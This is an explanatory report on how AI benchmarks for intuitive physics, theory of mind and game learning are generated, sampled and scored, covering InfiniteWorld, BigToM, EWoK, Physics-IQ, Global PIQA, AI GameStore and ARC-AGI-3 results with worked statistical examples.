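Under ordinary physics, a system that remembers what usually happens and a system that runs a model of the scene will give the same answer, so a right answer doesn't tell them apart. Their answers differ when the physics is altered. As with putting a rubber mat under the mug of coffee, someone with a generative model only has to change one number and run the scene again.

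The question about which factor had changed always included the option that nothing had. The table shows how often, in percent, six models wrongly chose that option for videos with altered physics, and how often they answered correctly with the video. The last column was calculated for this report from the paper's totals.

| Model | "Nothing changed", text only | "Nothing changed", with video | Right on altered videos | Right on ordinary videos |
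|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95 | 64 | 21 | 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 35 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemma4-12B | 39 | 33 | 26 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 21 | 34 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 10 | 59 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 5 | 53 | 14 |

Qwen3.8-27B usually reported ordinary physics whatever the video showed, as Zhang and colleagues feared. Sol and Luna made the opposite mistake and reported a change in most of the videos that had none. If the test had contained only altered worlds, Luna would have appeared almost never to fall back on familiar physics, but only because it seldom chose "nothing changed" for any video.

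Some models may also have used clues other than motion. The layout of a scene depends on which factor is altered, so scenes with altered restitution may have a staircase, while scenes with altered gravity may have objects set up to float. With shuffled frames, Sol still got 38.8% right on this task, keeping nearly half of its gain over text alone. However, shuffled frames contain some evidence about motion, so the layouts may not explain this result.

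Running a model of an altered world requires knowing which factor has changed and by how much. Sol had trouble judging how much. It answered correctly 86% of the time when a third video had the same physics as two others, but 32% of the time when the third differed only in the amount of the change.

### A trillion worlds without a melting ice cube

Six factors can form 15 pairs, of which InfiniteWorld has seven. There are 2^6, or 64, possible combinations, from changing none of the factors to changing all six, and InfiniteWorld has 14 of them. The other 50 would be easy to add. Giving each factor 100 values would produce 100^6, or a trillion, different worlds. But ice wouldn't melt, a rope wouldn't snap and a magnet wouldn't pick up a nail in any of them, because none of the six factors involves heat, breakage or magnetism.

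A scenario generator can produce only the kinds of objects and events that its designers thought of and knew how to program, so their own model of the world limits what the test can cover. They have to supply the blocks, the forces and whatever else can happen, but they don't have to foresee each outcome. A simulated pile of blocks may well fall in a way that surprises them.

A little algebra shows why more scenes don't help. Suppose a generator can produce a share c of the situations a capacity applies to, and a system fails on at most a share p of those. We know nothing about the other situations, so the system might fail on all of them:

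overall failure rate ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

Suppose a generator covers 30% of the physical situations that come up in a kitchen. If a system passes 3,000 random scenes, its failure rate on the covered situations, p, is below about 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is only known to be below about 70.03%, because it could fail in every situation the generator leaves out. After three million scenes, p is below about 0.0001%, but the overall limit is still about 70%. A tester can lower that limit by adding new kinds of situations, or by finding evidence that the system handles the missing kinds with the same mechanism it uses for the covered ones.

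### Rules, templates and cameras

ExploreToM, the generator of false-belief stories, gets its correct answers from hand-written rules about who learns what. Sclar and colleagues say that having to write these rules limits how many types of action they can add. The rules leave out anything the programmers didn't make into an action, such as forgetting, or realizing from a trail of crumbs that someone has moved a cake.

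A language model can supply more variety by filling in a template. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) made the BigToM stories this way in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Their template has slots for what a person wants, sees and believes, an event that changes the situation, and whether the person notices. In one of GPT-4's stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. GPT-4 also wrote what Noor would believe if she saw the swap and if she didn't, and the template determined which belief was correct in each version. There were 200 stories with 25 versions each, for a total of 5,000 items.

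The settings range from a coffee shop to the bottom of the sea, but every story has the same structure, which doesn't include lies or what one person thinks another believes. Gandhi and colleagues also found commonsense errors in about 3% of the items. Some of the remaining answers are less certain than the answer key suggests. When people had to infer a character's belief from the character's actions, they chose the official answer only 82% of the time for true beliefs and 72% for false ones. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to real uncertainty about what the character had noticed.

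In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) filled their templates from lists of over 500 names, objects and places instead of with a language model. They labelled the entries by type, so that only something that can bounce goes into a sentence about bouncing. They filled each of 880 templates in five ways, which made about 4,400 items. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, Ali turns left, and the piano should now be on Ali's right.

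Here the designers decide the answer when they write the template, assuming it will hold for anything on the lists. One item has a cooler inside a car and treats it as plausible that Chao can't see the cooler. People disagreed, because a cooler is large and cars have windows. The designers had evidently not considered containers with windows, and generating more items from the same template would have repeated the mistake. In other cases people were wrong, as when many accepted that a bakery to the north of Chao would be to the south once Chao turned around. Ivanova and colleagues therefore treat human ratings as a useful check but keep their own labels as the answer key.

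Filming real events avoids having to program what happens. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 staged events, each filmed twice with three cameras. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five seconds. In one event, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes. The first take provides the right answer, and the second shows how much the outcome varies by chance. A score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is. Filming also suits models trained on real video, which might do badly on simulated scenes just because the scenes look artificial.

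But someone still has to choose the events, and some are hard to film. An eight-second clip can't show bread going stale, and nobody can film a room with sideways gravity. The designers also decide what to tell the model and how to compare the videos. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited these choices and judged 69 of the 198 text prompts unclear. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe toward a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed. A model generated a video in which the ball stopped before reaching the duck, which was physically possible but didn't match the film. The audit also found that in 59 videos, the scoring program counted movement unrelated to the event.

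Rädsch and colleagues say they revised 57.6% of the samples, though the problems they list affect 108 of the 198, or 54.5%. They then compared six video models on the old and new versions. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 kept their order and four reversed it, which gives a rank correlation of (11 − 4) / 15, or about 0.47. The clearer prompts and cleaned videos caused these changes, since the new scoring formula introduced at the same time did not affect the ranking. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports that the formula did not change the ranking of its own models either.

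*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods. It uses both filmed and simulated scenes, so it can test whether a model does as well on film as in simulation. Language models filled in the question templates, and people then corrected the results. But the scenes all illustrate three principles from a high school textbook (centre of mass, levers and inertia), so they still cover only a small part of intuitive physics.

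### Finding other designers

If one team's imagination is the limit, adding designers helps, but it helps less when they have similar backgrounds, because they overlook similar things. Suppose each designer has a 50% chance of overlooking a certain kind of situation. If their oversights are independent, the chance that ten designers all overlook it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. But if a fifth of all kinds of situations would never occur to anyone with a certain training, no number of designers with that training can cover more than 80%.

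*Global PIQA* (2025) shows both effects. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote questions about everyday life in over 100 languages. In the main set, 60% of the questions depend on local foods, customs or other knowledge that a single team would probably have missed. The organizers had asked for questions about physical objects, but so many submissions went beyond this that they widened the topic to common sense in general.

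The contributors were less independent than the number of countries suggests, however. Most were language researchers, and all followed the same guidelines. Each question needed one clearly right answer and one clearly wrong one, which ruled out situations that sensible people disagree about. The organizers then removed questions that looked trivial in English translation.

Members of the public have more varied backgrounds, but their scenarios are often unclear. Gandhi and colleagues asked 200 people to rate stories from several sources. They gave the lowest ratings to SocialIQa, a collection of 38,000 items written by online workers. In one item, Lee tries to stay calm when nobody answers a phone call, and the question is what Lee needs to do before this. The official answer is "pick up the phone", but "try again" is also an option and isn't obviously wrong. Testers can discard such items,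 as Wong and colleagues did with most of the comments on their sports tournaments. But unusual ideas are also harder to judge, so strict filtering may remove the ones testers were hoping to find. Popular games are another way to draw on the public's imagination.

Language models can write scenarios far more cheaply than people can, and sometimes they write them well. People rated the BigToM stories, which a model wrote to a tight template, at least as highly as stories by researchers. The results are less impressive without such a template. Of the Global PIQA contributors who started from language models' drafts, only two groups reported how many they kept, and they kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

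Tests written by a model may also favour that model. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for all three to translate. When a separate program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first. Each model's texts resembled one another even though the prompts asked for varied topics and styles. The study mostly used languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara, and the bias is probably smaller in English.

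*Silencer* (2025) also measured this kind of bias and attributes the largest part of it to wrong answers in the key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the repeated mistake is marked correct. Hand-written rules like ExploreToM's avoid this problem, and BigToM's template reduces it. Gandhi and colleagues also had Claude 2 write a second set of stories, and GPT-4 did about as well on those as on its own. This is some evidence against favouritism, but the two models could still share a gap. For example, if neither has learned that people can see into a parked car, neither will write a story that reveals this gap in the other.

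Testers could estimate how much they are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Similarly, if one team lists 40 kinds of situations, another lists 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. Together the teams have listed 70 of them. But the estimate assumes that the teams think independently. If they think of the same things and 35 kinds are on both lists, the estimate drops to 57. The teams would then seem to have found 55 of the 57, even if hundreds more had occurred to neither.

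## AI GameStore and the choice of which scenarios to draw

Even with a complete list of the kinds of situation people can reason about, testers would have to decide how often each kind should appear in a test. Suppose a system is right on 95% of common scenarios and 40% of rare ones. It scores about 92% if rare scenarios make up 5% of the test, and 67.5% if they make up half. The mix can also change which of two systems scores higher. A second system that is right on 88% of both kinds would score lower than the first if rare scenarios made up less than about 13% of the test, and higher if they made up more.

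Drawing scenarios at random doesn't solve this, because the tester still has to choose a distribution to draw from. A pollster can draw names from an electoral register, but there is no register of situations, so even a perfect score on 300 random items is evidence only about the distribution the tester chose. Testers could publish the 95% and 40% scores separately and let readers apply their own weights, but each group contains many kinds of scenario, which also need weights.

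### Four ways to weight scenarios

The psychologist Egon Brunswik called for "representative design", in which situations appear in experiments as they occur in life. He complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but chose situations for convenience. In a study he published in 1944, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular moments over several weeks and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. This approach suits a machine that will work in one known setting, but everyday life is repetitive, so a random sample can miss rare events. If a waiter spills one tray in 500, a random sample of 300 trays has a 55% chance of containing no spill.

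The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to weight situations by simplicity. They defined a system's intelligence as a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

weight of an environment = 2^(−K)

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a million times less. This rule gives every computable environment some weight, but a crowded restaurant would hardly count next to a single falling ball. Nobody can apply the rule exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language.

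Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers list the features on which experiments can differ, treat each possible experiment as a point in a space whose dimensions are those features, and draw points from all over it. An even spread would give rare combinations as much weight as common ones, but what counts as even depends on how each feature is measured. The mug with a friction coefficient of 0.4 starts to slide at a tilt of about 22 degrees. It stays put in 27% of the scenes if a tester spreads the tilts evenly between 0 and 80 degrees, but in 7% if the tester spreads the tangent of the tilt evenly over the same range.

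A fourth possibility is to weight situations by what people would make and enjoy. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing machines on games that people design for other people. Their "Multiverse of Human Games" is the set of all such games anyone could think of, together with how likely each is to be created and to spread. They argue that games are miniatures of real activities and prepare players for real problems, and that games people enjoy are neither trivial nor impossibly hard. This is a reasonable argument for breadth, but enjoyment is an odd guide to everyday life because games tend to leave out dull events, such as waiting for water to boil, and exaggerate fun ones, such as knocking over towers.

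### Test items are a sample too

Whichever distribution testers choose, their items are only a sample from it. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about experiments on language. Researchers would test 20 nouns and 20 verbs on a group of people and draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Their margins of error accounted for the choice of people but not the choice of words, even though another 20 nouns might have given a different result.

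Ignoring the noise in single answers, the uncertainty in an average score has two parts:

standard error = √(variance between people / number of people + variance between items / number of items)

Suppose 100 people answer questions about 20 scenarios. The standard deviation is 10 points for people's average scores and 20 points for the scenarios' average scores. If we count only the variation among people, the standard error is 1 point and the margin of error is about 2 points. If we also count the variation among scenarios, the standard error is √(1 + 20), or 4.6 points, and the margin grows to about 9. Testing a million people would barely reduce that margin, but using 80 scenarios would roughly halve it. A test of a single machine has no group of people to average over, so most of the uncertainty comes from the scenarios.

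### A hundred games from the charts

To put their idea into practice, Ying and colleagues started with the top 100 games in each of five categories on Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries. That makes 7,500 chart places, though a worldwide hit may take up many of them. They also took 500 independent games from Steam, an online store for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5.

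A language model then rated how suitable each remaining game was. A suitable game had to be playable within a few minutes, simple enough to rebuild in a web browser, and possible to score with a number. It also couldn't require much special knowledge, as poker does. The researchers kept 100 games.

The researchers couldn't easily use the original games because they belong to companies, run on different systems and may have been in the models' training data. So Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. A program checked it for bugs, and then one of the researchers played it and asked for changes until it was playable and engaging, which took 4.7 rounds on average. When 25 people compared the ten public games with clips of the originals, they rated the similarity of the game mechanics at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games. The researchers keep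 the other 90 games private.

AI GameStore had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game. It also tested seven models that accept images, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For the models, each game paused after every second of play. The model then received the latest screenshots, the game's description and its own notes, and chose its actions for the next second. Including these pauses, the models took about 12 to 18 times as long as people. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100.

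### Where the 8.5 comes from

Some games award a handful of points and others thousands, so the researchers first put every result on the same scale:

normalized score = 100 × model's score / median human score

They raised any result below 1 to 1 and lowered any result above 10,000 to 10,000. They then took the geometric mean, which for 100 games is the hundredth root of all the scores multiplied together.

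A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model scores zero in 35 games and 27 in each of the other 65. The lowest allowed score is 1, so the zeros count as 1 and the geometric mean is 27^0.65, or 8.5. The ordinary average would be about 18. The same results would give a geometric mean of 3.8 if the lowest allowed score were 0.1, and 15 if it were 5.

A single extreme score can distort an ordinary average. If the model scored 10,000 in just one of the 65 games, by pressing a key faster than any person can, its ordinary average would jump to 118, which would make it look better than human. Its geometric mean would rise only from 8.5 to 9.0. Ying and colleagues report that medians give results similar to geometric means, so the gap between models and people doesn't depend on using the geometric mean.

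The geometric mean is especially sensitive to games in which a model makes almost no progress. If the invented model scored 10 in each of the 35 games it failed, its overall score would rise to 19. Doubling its score in each of the other 65 would raise it only to 13. The real models scored below 1% of the human median in roughly 30% to 40% of the games and mostly between 10% and 30% in the rest, though they beat the median person in a few simple ones. So GPT-5.2's overall score of 8.5 doesn't describe how well it played a typical game.

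The human median is also uncertain, because only about 11 people played each game. By Clark's argument, another set of games might have produced a different winner. A table in the paper's appendix puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 9.0 and GPT-5.2 at 6.7. The table probably covers only the ten public games, although its heading refers to all 100. Its margins of error are far too wide for 100 games (2.7 to 16.2 for GPT-5.2).

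### What the filters kept

In GamesBeat's *Inside Arkadium’s GameLab* (2026), an article sponsored by a games company, Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped create AI GameStore, suggests measuring progress by how many of the games on the app stores' top charts today's models can learn and play. AI GameStore's 100 games are a narrower test, because its filters removed most of the games on the charts.

The charts already favour popular games, and requiring 10,000 reviews favours them further. The suitability rating then removed games that take hours, and the rebuilt versions have no cursor, no other human players and a two-minute limit on episodes. The excluded games belong to the "Multiverse" but had no chance of being selected. As with melting ice in InfiniteWorld, drawing more games from the same source would not show how models handle them.

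Ying and colleagues looked for gaps in their set of 100 games by comparing the games' descriptions with those of about 345,000 others. The closest matches came from 29 of 31 large genre families, but they found too few story games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes. Games with similar descriptions can still make different demands on players. A two-minute browser game about running a city could have a description similar to that of a 50-hour one and require none of the same planning.

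The researchers also rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of seven abilities. The table groups the games by the ability they demand most and gives the models' geometric mean for each group.

| Main demand | Games | Models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and movement | 39 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| Several, none dominant | 30 | 4.7 |
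| Working out hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0 | – |

With the games in these proportions, the group scores combine to about 7.3. If the seven groups that contain any games counted equally, as in an even spread over a mapped space, the scores would combine to about 5.8. A suite of purely visual games would give 15.5. These figures differ only in how the groups are weighted, since the models' results are the same in all three cases.

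### Physical and social expectations in the games

Six games mainly about physics and one mainly about other minds are a weak basis for conclusions about intuitive physics or folk psychology. More games require some of either ability, but a low score on them is hard to interpret. In the game modeled on Angry Birds, where players launch birds at targets, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, which suggests it ignored gravity. But it also often fired away from the targets, which could mean it misread the picture or the controls. A *Physion* clip with a yes-or-no question at least avoids the problem of controls.

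The games test folk psychology even less well. According to Ying and colleagues, most of the computer-controlled characters don't reason about what the player thinks or adapt to it. A player can learn that a guard walks back and forth without attributing any beliefs to the guard, so these games can't replace the false-belief stories.

The ratings are fairly reliable. Three of the researchers rated every game independently and agreed well overall (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement on one ability was only 0.56. To check that the scores measure the intended abilities, the researchers compared how different tests ranked the seven models. The ranking on games that demand physical reasoning correlated at 0.90 with the ranking on PIQA, a written test of practical physical knowledge, and the ranking on games that demand social reasoning correlated at 0.82 with the ranking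 on a theory-of-mind test. But the overall ranking also correlated at 0.94 with a general index of model ability. Stronger models may do better on everything, in which case these correlations don't show that the games measure physical or social reasoning in particular.

### Newer models on unfamiliar games

The seven models are now old, but the paper includes one later result. Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work as an agent, scored 12.5 on the ten public games with Opus 4.6, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up. The paper attributes the gain to better software around the model, but the model was also newer, and 12.5 is within the margin of error for Opus 4.5 (2.1 to 16.9).

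Models have improved much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation with no stated rules or goals. People can solve all of the games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% when Alberto reviewed its successor's results in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The table shows later scores in percent, with and without software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
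|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The figures for Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The rest come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

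The standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The models on AI GameStore also had only their notes and recent history, so their scores may understate what they could have done with their reasoning preserved. But high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show how the newest models would do on AI GameStore, because ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based and AI GameStore's often require timing.

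*AtariBench*, a November 2026 test on 20 old video games, keeps games that distinguish between models. This makes it better for ranking them, but if a game drops out because every model wins or every model loses, the average no longer estimates how models do on Atari games in general. The test also compared general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with programs trained on one game each, and the specialized programs came first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), 13 models wrote programs to play simple games, and their average joint score was only 0.155. Neither test included the newest models in the table.

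### How quickly a system learns a new game

A score after two minutes mixes what a player already knew with what it learned. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, had proposed measuring the learning itself. They count a game as novel if its rules, objects or goals are hidden at first or change during play; changing the layout of a familiar game isn't enough. They also want the games to be easy for ordinary people to learn, and varied enough to require different kinds of knowledge, such as how objects move or what other players want.

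One theory is that people learn new games quickly because they use general knowledge to judge which rules are plausible. In Bayesian terms, this knowledge determines how probable they consider each rule before the first move.

In one game they describe, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. Suppose one player expects added objects to weigh things down, and so starts out 50% sure that the block will make the balloon sink. Another player considers this one of 20 equally likely rules and starts out 5% sure. If the balloon always sinks under this rule and sinks 10% of the time under the others, seeing it sink once makes the first player 91% sure of the rule and the second only 34% sure. The second player needs to see it sink three times to pass 91%. The number of trials a system needs is therefore evidence about the general expectations it brings to a game, including its intuitive physics.

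The proposal would measure how many attempts a system needs to reach the average human score, and examine how it explores and what it has learned about the rules. Success alone doesn't show that a system has understood a game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which a model beat a level without understanding the game, so it did no better afterwards.

GPT-6 Astra did much better on both counts. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. By the proposal's main measure, it learned these games faster than people do, and its notes are direct evidence that it was building a model of each game.

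A system can also learn a game quickly because it resembles others in its training data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 gained far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

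According to the 2025 proposal, games will stop being novel, so a program should keep producing new ones by changing the rules, goals or number of players of existing games. The designers of such a program would again have to choose a distribution, this time over the changes. Small changes would favour systems that know the original games, while large ones might produce games that people can't learn either.

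Some learning also takes far longer than any of these tests allow. Epoch AI had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex card game, up to 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. One playthrough of the part Epoch AI used takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game may take dozens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved over the 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21.
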